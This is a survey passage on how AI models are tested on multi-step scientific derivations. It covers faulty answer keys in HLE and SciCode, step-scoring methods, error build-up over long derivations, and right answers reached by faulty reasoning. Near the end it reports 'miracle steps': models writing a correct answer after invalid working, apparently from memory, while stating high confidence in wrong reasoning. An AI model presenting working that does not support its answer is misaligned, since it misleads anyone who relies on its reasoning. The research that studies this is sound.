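In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Using expert review and its own AI tools, it found that 29% of the answers (give or take 3.7 points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, and people have made only a handful of atoms of it. Theory predicts that it would be a solid, and some chemists doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

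Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, responded with their own review in a revised version of their paper. They put the rate of expert disagreement on biology, chemistry and health questions at about 18% and argue that this is normal for difficult tests in these fields. They add that the rate would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which they consider closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object. Even 18% is large compared with the few percentage points that often separate leading models.

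In *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions on the test. They found 668 sound as written, revised 1,143, and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid. Two outside teams of experts independently proposed repairs, AI models suggested others, and in-house experts made the final choice.

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, so the total doesn't show that 46% of the questions had been unfair to models. The scores give a better estimate. After the revisions, GPT-5.2's score rose by 10.0 points on all the text-only questions and by 38.0 points on those where the question or key had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 10.0/38.0, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models in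 the study, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident, because correct answers given with high confidence are marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions.

When models help to repair a test for models, the new answer keys may favour the answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement among models as proof. Alibaba also makes Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the models with published results, but that model's gain of 8.2 points was among the smaller ones.

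The estimates for physics vary more. The Yale-led audit judged 86 (43%) of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions faulty, without looking at those the model had passed. Of the physics questions they did not pass, Zhai and colleagues marked about two-thirds as uncertain, so their work can neither confirm nor refute the 43% figure. A Durham-led study found 16 faulty answer keys among 99 HLE questions.

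### Faults in tests of scientific code

Multi-step tests have the same faults, and one error in the answer key can lose a model more marks. SciCode, a widely used test of scientific programming, splits research problems into steps. The model writes code for each step, and a program compares the output with stored values. A problem counts as solved only if every step passes.

Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, checked all 65 problems used for scoring and found 263 defects. They dropped one problem because it had no unique answer. In 58 of the other 64, they found a total of 192 defects that could make the grading program reject correct code. Spotting 150 of these took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

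The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, was that the answer key relied on a convention the question never stated, like the spin convention in CritPt. Another 33 keys were wrong, one because of a sign error in a formula. Some tests required agreement to within one part in 10¹⁵, which is finer than the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, so correct programs failed because of rounding. Others expected the solver to reproduce a particular sequence of random numbers.

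After the corrections, the scores of twelve models rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on single steps, and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. Whole-problem scores rose more because one faulty step had been enough to fail a problem. The ranking also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro falling from first to sixth on whole problems. Most of these scores come from a single run, though, so small differences may be due to chance.

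The defects did not always make a model fail. Only six problems had no defect of the kind that rejects correct code, yet Seed 2.1 Pro solved 17 on the original test, so it passed at least 11 of the flawed ones. A missing convention doesn't affect the result when the model happens to choose the one in the key.

Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves and acknowledge that this does not replace an outside check. They maintain that they added only what a well-posed problem needs. They also made eight lenient tests stricter, which they would not have done if they had only wanted to raise scores. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) offers a little outside support. The researchers had an AI tool look for mistakes in SciCode solutions, then read 20 of its warnings about code that had passed the tests. Some warnings traced back to contradictions in SciCode's instructions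 or to tests too weak to tell different outputs apart, but the researchers did not establish which warnings pointed to real defects.

Models score close to the maximum on the corrected SciCode when they also receive the scientific background that experts wrote for each step. Without that background, GPT-5.5's score on whole problems falls from 90.6% to 65.6%. On one problem about tiny particles held in place by light, GPT-5.5 and two other models each derived a different equation for the energy, and all three were wrong.

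## How is a multi-step derivation turned into a test?

A derivation is one continuous argument, but a grader needs separate parts to mark. Test makers can ask for each step in turn, map which formulas depend on which, or list the points a good answer should make. They can also write a program that generates a problem and records the steps of the solution.

### Asking for each step in turn

SciCode, released in 2024, has 80 research problems divided into 338 steps, and 65 of the problems count towards the score. One problem is about the Haldane model, which describes electrons on a honeycomb lattice. A whole number called the Chern number distinguishes the model's phases, and the solver has to map that number over a range of parameters. The solver first writes a function that builds the Hamiltonian, the matrix that determines the electrons' energies. A second function uses the Hamiltonian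 to compute the Chern number, and a third repeats the calculation over a grid of parameter values.

In SciCode's original tests, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 4.6% of whole problems without the experts' background notes. On the corrected SciCode, GPT-5.5 now solves 65.6% without the notes.

CritPt applies the same idea to theoretical physics, with formulas and numbers as answers. Physicists write the challenges and their checkpoints from their own unpublished research. One challenge concerns the holographic Weyl anomaly in eight dimensions. In a Weyl anomaly, a quantum theory loses its symmetry under changes of scale, and "holographic" means that the solver calculates the anomaly from a theory of gravity with one extra dimension. Abram notes that answers to unpublished problems are harder for a model to look up, but adds that such problems are costly to produce and reflect the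 biases of the researchers who write them.

CritPt's published ranking counts only final answers to the challenges, not the checkpoints, so the best-known score from this multi-step test is a single-answer score. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a page about an AI research agent, lists GPT-5.5 Pro first in May 2026, with 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 32%, and 87.5% on the audited version.

### Supplying the correct earlier results

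When steps are linked, the test maker has to decide whether the model starts the second step from the correct answer to the first or from its own answer.

Suppose a model's first function builds the Haldane Hamiltonian with the wrong sign on the term for hops between second neighbours. This reverses the sign of every nonzero Chern number. The second and third functions call the first, so their output is wrong even if their own code is correct, and the model passes none of the three steps. If the test supplies a correct Hamiltonian before the second step, the same model passes two of three. The lower score shows that the model could not have finished the project alone, and the higher one shows which parts it can do. Testers can run SciCode either way, so two SciCode scores are comparable only if they come from the same setting.

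*Sci-MMR*, the test built from the arguments of published papers, normally requires models to extract the evidence from figures before they reason about it. When Li and colleagues instead supplied the evidence as statements written by experts, accuracy rose by 19.1 to 37.0 points, depending on the model. On the hardest tasks, the best score rose from 29.6% to 69.1%. Most of the remaining errors must come from the reasoning, because the models no longer had to read the figures.

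Helping a model with a step makes little difference if it could already do that step. When Gull and colleagues added the governing equations to the questions in *EngTrace*, the small model gpt-oss-20b gained 6.8 points, partly because it ran out of space less often. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini changed by less than 5 points.

### Mapping which formulas depend on which

Checkpoints require the solver to answer in a set order. A test can instead let the solver write freely and then search the response for important formulas. *PRISM-PHYSICS* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) arranges the formulas of each reference solution in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each formula to the ones derived from it and no path leads back to its start.

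The score is

S = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|

where F is the set of all formulas in the graph, M is the set that the solver wrote correctly, and Anc(M) is the set of their ancestors, meaning every formula from which a chain of arrows leads to a member of M. The vertical bars mean "the number of formulas in". If a solver writes a later formula correctly, the rule also gives credit for the formulas needed to reach it.

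One of the test's problems is about a leaking bucket. A rope pulls a bucket of mass M, holding a mass m of water, up a well with a steady force P. The bucket starts at rest, the water leaks out at a steady rate, and the bucket is empty after a time τ. The solver has to find its velocity v at that moment. The reference solution has five formulas, in which M′ is the total mass at time t and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a solver skips the third and makes a mistake in the fifth:

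| | Formula | Follows from | Solver's work | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M′ = M + m − mt/τ | – | correct | 1 |
| 2 | M′ dv/dt = P − M′g | – | correct | 1 |
| 3 | dv = [P/(M + m − mt/τ) − g] dt | 1 and 2 | missing | 1 |
| 4 | v = ∫₀^τ P dt/(M + m − mt/τ) − gτ | 3 | correct | 1 |
| 5 | v = (Pτ/m) ln[(M + m)/M] − gτ | 4 | fraction upside down | 0 |

The solver wrote formulas 1, 2 and 4. Formula 4 depends on formula 3, so formula 3 counts too, and the score is 4/5. Counting only the written formulas would give 3/5, and a single-answer test would give zero.

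No arrow in the graph runs from formula 1, which is about the leak, to formula 2, Newton's second law, so a solver who writes only formula 2 gets no point for formula 1. A simpler rule that gave credit for everything before a matched formula in the reference solution would wrongly award that point.

Every formula in the graph must lead to a final answer, so under the graph rule a solver who writes only formula 5 gets 5/5. On a problem with one final answer, the graph therefore adds information only when that answer is wrong.

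A program checks whether two formulas match by giving random values to all the variables but one, solving both formulas for the remaining variable and comparing the results. It accepts the match after at least ten successful trials with no disagreement. The problems come from a published collection of questions from American PhD qualifying exams. A language model rewrote them and drew the graphs, and the results went through further automated checks for faults. In the bucket problem, the scanned solution had a multiplication sign where the book had a minus, and the rewriting step corrected it. The published percentages imply a total of 1,342 problems.

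Zhao and colleagues tested the scores by having two experts mark DeepSeek-V3's solutions to 70 problems, with a third expert to settle large differences. The graph scores agreed with the experts' at a Kendall's τ_b of 0.346, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, 0.346 would mean that about 67% of pairs of solutions were in the same order under both sets of scores, compared with 50% by chance. A language-model judge reached 0.294, but it was at a disadvantage because it could mark a solution only right or wrong. The graph score is therefore related to expert judgement but is a rough guide to the quality of one solution.

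In the original 2025 tests, the best model, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, scored 54.1% on steps and 29.4% on final answers. Zhao and colleagues concluded that scoring only final answers severely underestimates reasoning ability. However, the audit of physics tests later found that the matching program, which also marks the steps, often rejected correct answers. Both scores are therefore probably too low, and some of the gap may come from correct final answers that the program failed to recognise.

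### Listing the points a good answer should make

Some research tasks do not reduce to a chain of formulas. OpenAI's FrontierScience, released in December 2025, covers these in its Research track, which has 60 open-ended tasks in physics, chemistry and biology, each with a ten-point rubric. Its separate Olympiad track has 100 single-answer questions.

One chemistry task is about nickel phthalocyanine, a flat molecule with nitrogen atoms linking the parts of its ring. The solver must analyse what happens when carbon-based groups replace some of those nitrogens. The rubric has separate points for topics such as how to make the new compounds, how their shape changes and how they absorb light. A response can earn the points in any order, and a model marks it.

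A response to a Research task passes if it earns at least seven points, so the pass rate is sensitive to small score changes near that threshold. A model that earned six points on every task would have a pass rate of zero, and one more point on each would raise it to 100%. When FrontierScience launched, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track. Those results are a year old and are a poor guide to current models. More recently, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on FrontierScience from 61% to 72% by training it on derivations from its own question-building system.

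Rubrics differ in how much they leave to the marker's judgment. *PhysMaster* (2025), which presents an AI system for physics research, has a language model mark each criterion as satisfied or not. Numerical answers may be off by up to 5% unless the task sets another tolerance. All-or-nothing marking leaves less room for generosity, but a nearly complete argument gets the same mark as a missing one.

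Adding up points can also hide a failure in the main part of the task. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) describes 50 physics tasks based on published studies. Each task fixes the question, the physical setting and the computing resources, but leaves the method open. Responses get marks for separate aspects, such as whether they set up the problem correctly. They also get a rating from RC0 to RC4 for how fully they resolve the research question, where RC0 means the main object of the study is missing or invalid. A response can do well on the separate marks without fully answering the question.

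### Generating a problem with its working

An expert who writes a rubric or a graph has to do so again for every new problem. *EngTrace*'s templates avoid this repeated work.

One template asks for the peak flow of rainwater from an area of land, Q = CiA/360. Here Q is in cubic metres per second, i is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, A is the area in hectares, and C is the share of the rain that runs off. The program might choose 4 hectares with C = 0.80, 6 hectares with C = 0.30, and rainfall of 54 mm/h. It then computes

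C = (0.80 × 4 + 0.30 × 6)/10 = 0.50

Q = 0.50 × 54 × 10/360 = 0.75 m³/s

The grader looks for the total area of 10 hectares, the average coefficient of 0.50 and the flow of 0.75. On another run, the program might choose a single type of land, so there would be no averaging step. In 92 of the 150 templates, different numbers or conditions can change the reasoning as well as the result.

An error in a template would affect every problem it generates, so three experts reviewed each template. Gull and colleagues mixed in templates with deliberate errors, four for each branch of engineering, and every expert rejected all four in their branch. The experts also found unintended faults, and certification took six rounds.

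The evaluation uses 15 problems from each template, 2,250 in all. A response gets credit for an intermediate quantity if it states the value to within 0.5%, allowing for a change of units. A program searches the response for each quantity, and a language model checks any that the program does not find. The coverage score is the share of the reference quantities that the response gets credit for.

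To check this method, fifteen experts marked 300 responses from five other models. The experts credited 93.0% of the quantities that the grader credited, and the grader credited 98.9% of those that the experts credited. The final-answer check agreed with the experts on 93.0% of responses. Gull and colleagues chose most of the grader's settings using the same responses, so agreement may be lower on new ones. On responses from the models in the main evaluation, experts confirmed 83 of 98 judgements that a model had reached a quantity.

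In the 2026 results, the final-answer scores of eleven models ranged from 80.8% for gpt-oss-20b to 98.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Coverage ranged from 81.2% for gpt-oss-20b to 92.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. The models also differed in how reliably they solved repeated problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved all 15 problems for 90% of the templates, while gpt-oss-20b did so for only 31%. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46% to 59% of the intermediate quantities. Chance matches would account for at most 17.5%.

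### When a correct solution takes another route

The main objection to scoring steps is that a problem can have several valid solutions, while the answer key usually contains only one. A solver who takes a different route can lose marks without making a mistake.

An *EngTrace* problem on fluid flow shows how many marks this can cost. The velocity has components u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and the question asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at the point (1.3, 1.1). The formula is

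ω = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y

The reference working puts numbers into each derivative, which gives 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts them to get 3.9. One model simplified the formula first:

ω = 2x − (−x) = 3x = 3 × 1.3 = 3.9

The answer and the method are both correct, and the second method is shorter. But the response includes only one of the three listed quantities, leaving out 2.6 and −1.3, so its coverage is 1/3.

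The language model that checks missing quantities classified the other two as unnecessary for this response. Gull and colleagues still give no credit in such cases, because the classification is not reliable enough. They tested the checker on 88 incorrect values that the responses did not contain, and it labelled 22 of them unnecessary. A grader that gave credit for quantities labelled unnecessary would be fairer to alternative routes but would also miss some real gaps.

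The choice of which quantities to count can affect comparisons between models. When only matching numbers count, Claude Sonnet 5 covers significantly more of the reference working than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the difference is no longer significant once the unnecessary quantities are left out. Coverage is therefore better evidence of how closely a model follows the reference method than of how well it reasons.

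The problem is worse when the reference is wrong. Abram points out that a test based on reproducing published papers would fail a system that found a mistake in a paper and derived the correct result.

A graph solves part of the problem, because any route that ends in the right answer gets full marks. But a solver who takes a different route and gets the wrong answer can still lose marks for correct steps. In the bucket problem, it would be equally valid to integrate over the falling mass instead of over time, but Zhao and colleagues list integrals with a changed variable among the equivalent forms that their program can miss. If a solver did this and also inverted the fraction in the last line, the program might recognise only formulas 1 and 2 and give 2/5, whereas the solver in the table got 4/5 with the same mistake.

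Another remedy is to mark the solver's own steps without matching them to a reference. *PhysElite* (2026), a test of olympiad-level physics, divides each response into its main steps. A correct step gets 1, a sound idea with a local slip gets 0.5, and a wrong or irrelevant step gets 0. This is fair to unusual methods, but the score depends on how the grader divides the response. If the score is the average over the steps, a derivation with one wrong step gets 75% when divided into four steps and 87.5% when divided into eight. The grader also has to recognise valid physics that is not in the reference.

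*PHYRD* divides 106 theoretical-physics problems into 504 parts, each of which requires a specific result. Zhang and colleagues accept any valid derivation of that result. In one problem, the solver has to derive a theorem about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, in the limit of very low energy. The question supplies the starting formula for the interaction, and separate parts require the contributions from the particles' orbital motion and from their spin. The solver cannot just quote the known theorem, because the result has to follow from the supplied formula.

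Sixty-three of the problems ask for published results. The other 43 change a condition in the original study so that its argument may no longer work. On the 63 problems with published results, GPT-5.6 Sol without tools got 88.3% of the parts right on average and solved 68.3% of the problems completely. The five models tested gave 315 responses to these problems, of which 133 fell short of a complete solution, and 78 of those missed only one part. On the 43 changed problems, GPT-5.6 Sol completely solved 74.4% without tools and 79.1% with them.

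Models can choose their method, but the marking is not lenient. Of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong in the first group, 20 were incomplete or unsupported, a category that includes results stated without the derivation the question asked for. Under the graph rule, a correct final formula with no derivation would have earned full marks.

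## How do errors build up over a long derivation?

A long derivation can go wrong even when every step is easy. Suppose it has n steps and a solver gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

P = pⁿ

Over 20 steps, a solver with 95% accuracy per step completes about 36% of derivations, and one with 98% accuracy completes about 67%, nearly twice as many.

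| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 69 steps |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here H is the derivation length at which the success rate falls to s. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles this length. An improvement from 98% to 99% adds only one point on a test of single steps, but it lets the solver complete derivations twice as long at the same success rate.

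The pⁿ formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, that the solver never repairs a mistake, and that any mistake spoils the answer. Real derivations can break all four assumptions.

### Errors that come in clusters

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its derivations and gets 90% of the steps right on the other half, so it averages 95% per step. If each derivation has 20 steps, the model completes all of the first group and 12% of the second without error, or 56% overall, whereas the formula 0.95^20 gives 36%.

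*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on software tasks in which an agent sends requests to other programs. It scored each subtask alone and then in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain's grader checks only the final result and the earlier results it depends on. The failures were also clustered. After Wan and colleagues excluded two chains with suspect grading, two of the remaining nine accounted for about three-quarters of the failures across 19 models.

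Scientific code shows a similar pattern. On the corrected version of SciCode, the weakest of twelve models passed 84% of individual steps. Problems have about four steps each, so if errors were independent, that model would solve roughly 50% of whole problems. But all twelve solved at least 69%.

An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On each turn, the model received a word and added its number to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained at least one error. The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn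 100.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Under the pⁿ formula, GPT-5's result means about one error in 10,000 steps. Both models are from 2025, and the steps are much simpler than those in a physics derivation.

Steps also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the risk of error in a long text comes from a few key decisions. The paper offers no new measurements, and its argument concerns tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, but the same arithmetic applies to derivations. If four of 20 steps each have a 90% chance of success and the other 16 are certain to succeed, the solver completes the derivation 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. Adding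 20 more steps that are certain to succeed would not change that figure.

A step has no fixed size, so accuracy per step depends on how the marker divides the derivation. A solver who completes 67% of derivations has an accuracy of 98% per step if the marker divides each one into 20 steps, but 92% if the marker uses five.

### Can models repair their mistakes?

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open-weight models partway through a solution, inserted a wrong step and let them continue. The models usually recovered, often after writing something like "Wait", and the result held on 231 science problems. On mathematics problems, recovery lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32% for eight of the models, and nearly fivefold for the ninth. However, the researchers used only problems that all the models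 had already solved.

Models are worse at recovering from their own mistakes than from errors inserted into their reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning on grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer even though their written reasoning had ended with a wrong one. Without inserted errors, when a model's reasoning ended with a wrong answer, the final answer was right at most 11% of the time. That figure leaves out mistakes that the model corrected while still reasoning. A likely reason is that an inserted error interrupts a solution the model can find, while its own errors tend to occur where it lacks the ability to find one.

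Detecting an error is also not enough to fix it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell right from wrong reasoning using a model's internal activity. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models still rated their confidence in wrong reasoning at 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.87 for right reasoning. The researchers could not use the internal signal to correct the errors.

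In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained a small model to solve equations. The model was more accurate when it wrote out the current equation more often, but it also tended to carry any error in that equation into later steps. A test that asks for intermediate results may therefore change the performance it is meant to measure.

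### CFE-Bench: whole problems and single steps

CFE-Bench, from *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compares the two directly on science problems. It contains 449 homework and exam problems from university courses, 305 in text alone and 144 with images. About 63% are in physics and mathematics. A language model split each instructor's solution into steps, each with a question and an answer, and human experts checked the result.

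One problem has two metal plates joined by a wire, with a slightly conducting material between them. The material has thickness s, permittivity ε and conductivity σ, and starts with a uniform charge density ρ₀. The solver has to find the current i through the wire. The reference solution has 11 steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Current per unit area A at one plate | i/A = σE + ε dE/dt |
| 2. Electric field at that plate | E = ρs/(2ε) |
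| 3. Its rate of change | dE/dt = (s/2ε) dρ/dt |
| 4–5. Substitute and simplify | i/A = (σs/2ε)ρ + (s/2) dρ/dt |
| 6–7. Decay of the charge | ρ = ρ₀e^(−t/τ), with τ = ε/σ |
| 8. Its rate of change | dρ/dt = −(σ/ε)ρ₀e^(−t/τ) |
| 9. Substitute into the result of step 5 | two equal and opposite terms |
| 10–11. Combine them | i/A = 0, so i = 0 |

A small language model grades final answers by extracting the required values from the response and comparing each with the key. Gao and colleagues checked this method against expert marks on Gemini 3 Flash's responses to the text problems, and it agreed with the experts on 98.0% of them. Agreement was 96.7% when the grader compared the whole response with the key values, and 89.7% when it compared the whole response with the whole reference solution. The last method accepted about 20 wrong responses per run, while comparing extracted values accepted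 about one. A long, mostly correct solution can cause the grader to miss a wrong result at the end.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 59.7% of all the problems. That score is now a poor guide to what models can do, because Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 50% on *PLE* (2026), an engineering exam from October on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 14%.

Gao and colleagues ran the step tests only on problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed. They gave the model the problem, all the earlier steps with their correct answers, and the next question. It answered about 80% to 90% of these questions correctly. They conclude that the main difficulty is deriving correct intermediate results and keeping track of them, rather than solving single steps.

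However, at 85% per step, the pⁿ formula gives only a 17% chance of getting an 11-step problem right, so ordinary errors on single steps could explain many of the failures. Each question also specified what to do next, which the model would normally have to work out for itself.

In another experiment, the model was given part of the reference solution before trying the whole problem. One sub-question with its correct answer helped nearly as much as a long series of sub-questions without answers, while one sub-question without its answer helped little. Apparently, a correct intermediate result helped the model more than the plan laid out by the sub-questions.

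But an intermediate result can contain much of the solution. In the plate problem, anyone who has the result of step 9 only has to notice that two terms cancel. A result can also supply a missing fact. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* that ordinary models given the relevant facts scored at least 10% higher than versions trained to reason. The CFE-Bench experiment therefore can't show whether the model had lost track of a long argument or lacked a piece of physics.

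The number of steps explains little of the difference between solved and failed problems. On the text problems, the reference solutions averaged 10.9 steps when Gemini 3 Flash failed and about 10.6 when it succeeded. The gap was larger on the problems with images, at about 12.4 steps for failed problems and 11.0 for solved ones.

### Long tasks with easy steps

Models can score lower on longer derivations even when the task needs no scientific knowledge. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave models lists of facts and simple rules and asked whether a statement followed from them. A standard program answers even the largest of these questions in half a second. The depth of a question is the length of its longest chain of rules. GPT-5.5 was the best of eight models, but its accuracy fell to 67%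 at depth 20, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the others were close to chance beyond depth 10.

Deeper questions also contained more text, with a median of 62,000 tokens at depth 22. To separate the effects of text length and depth, the researchers gave four open-weight models questions of different depths about the same lists. Longer text and more steps both made the task harder. Accuracy at depth 0, which only requires looking up a fact, was 99% with a short list and 86% with a list of about 2,600 tokens. With the longer list, accuracy fell as depth increased, to 68% at depth 10.

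The errors were systematic, whereas the pⁿ formula assumes random slips. Several models increasingly answered "not provable" as the questions grew longer. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. Other models ran out of space before giving an answer. CFE-Bench also capped its reasoning models' written reasoning at 16,000 tokens, which could have lowered their scores on long problems.

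A low score on long scientific tasks may therefore reflect their length rather than the difficulty of the science. Test makers can check this by writing short and long versions of a task that need the same knowledge and reporting scores at each length. They should also state the token limit and whether the model could run code. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 out of 50 questions correctly on *TheoPhysEval*, so length is less of an obstacle for the best current agents.

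### All-or-nothing scoring and credit per step

The plate problem shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose one solver forgets the factor of 2 in step 2 and writes E = ρs/ε. This makes steps 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 wrong, but both terms in step 9 are doubled, so they still cancel and the final answer is right. A second solver loses the minus sign in step 8. The terms then add instead of cancelling, and steps 8 to 11 are wrong.

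| Scoring rule | Factor of 2 missing | Minus sign missing |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All 11 steps must match | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Share of steps that match the key | 6/11 (55%) | 7/11 (64%) |
| Share of steps that follow from the solver's earlier work | 10/11 (91%) | 10/11 (91%) |

Under credit for matching steps, the solver with the wrong answer scores higher because that solver's mistake came later. The last rule, which Sinha and colleagues use for their running totals, counts each mistake only once. It is fairer to both solvers, but the grader has to rework every step from the solver's own previous result.

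All-or-nothing scoring magnifies differences between strong models. Over 20 independent steps, models with 95% and 98% accuracy per step differ by 3 percentage points in average credit per step and by 31 points in the share of derivations they get entirely right. The larger gap is no stronger evidence that the models differ. On a test of 100 such derivations, the 31-point gap would be about 4.6 times its standard error and the 3-point gap about 5.2 times, because 100 derivation scores give a noisier estimate than 2,000 step scores.

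For weak models, all-or-nothing scoring hides differences between them. Accuracies of 80% and 85% per step would give about 1% and 4% on whole derivations, so the models would be hard to tell apart on a test of 100 derivations. Scoring each step would still show the five-point gap.

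## Does a right answer mean a right derivation, and who can tell?

In the plate problem, a solver who lost a factor of 2 still reached the right answer because two terms cancelled. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often models get the right answer despite an error in the working. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 HLE physics questions in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. The Durham-led team had already corrected the answer keys to 14 of the questions.

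| Final answer | Steps | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No error found | 130 |
| Right | At least one error | 24 |
| Wrong | At least one error | 83 |

Of the 154 right answers, 24 (16%) had an error in the steps, but most errors did little harm. Any false claim about the problem, the physics or the solution's own earlier steps counted as an error, even if the model later corrected it. Eight of the 24 errors were in an approach that the model abandoned or repaired. Seven were in side remarks that the answer did not need. Another seven were slips in numbers or algebra that left the result unchanged. In one of these, two sums contained the same wrong factor of +1 or −1, which became 1 when the sums were multiplied.

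The supporting argument failed in only two of the 24. One question listed three quantities and asked whether the last goes up or down when a mute is put on a violin's bridge. That quantity was the resonance frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls. The other question asked how many values in a series lie below 14. The model correctly answered three, but it claimed that the values above zero come in identical pairs, and counted zero plus one pair. The two values it counted as a pair are both below 14 but are not identical, at about 11.79 and 11.85.

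On this evidence, about 1% of right answers (2 of 154) had no valid argument behind them. With so few cases, the true rate for similar questions could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The lead author settled the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions. The markers also knew the right answers, which may have led them to miss subtle errors in solutions with correct final answers.

### Coincidences and miracle steps

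In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied right answers to math problems from a small Qwen model whose training had rewarded only correct final answers. Human annotators sorted 131 faults in the model's working into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero.

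Another 22 were numerical coincidences. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find where it started. Each round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so two rounds bring any point back to where it was. The model counted each operation as a round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Because two and six are both even, it still got the right answer.

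The remaining types included 21 *miracle steps*, in which a correct result suddenly follows invalid working. In one example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

To find out where such answers come from, the researchers made the model answer without working and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. By comparison, 64 different random guesses at an AIME question, whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, would include the right one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model probably remembered some answers from its training data, but they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

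A model given many attempts has many chances to be right by accident. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen model's pass@1024 was 26.7% when at least one solution had to have both sound working and the right answer, 31.2 points lower than its ordinary pass@1024. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the working, and its judgments agreed well with those of human experts.

Stronger models also made these mistakes. The researchers chose 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer at least once, but always with faulty working. GPT-5's working was faulty for 4 of its 29 right answers (14%), Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 8 of 27 (30%), and o4-mini's for 12 of 25 (48%). These rates are probably much higher than on ordinary problems, because the researchers selected for this kind of failure.

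### Agents that ignore their own evidence

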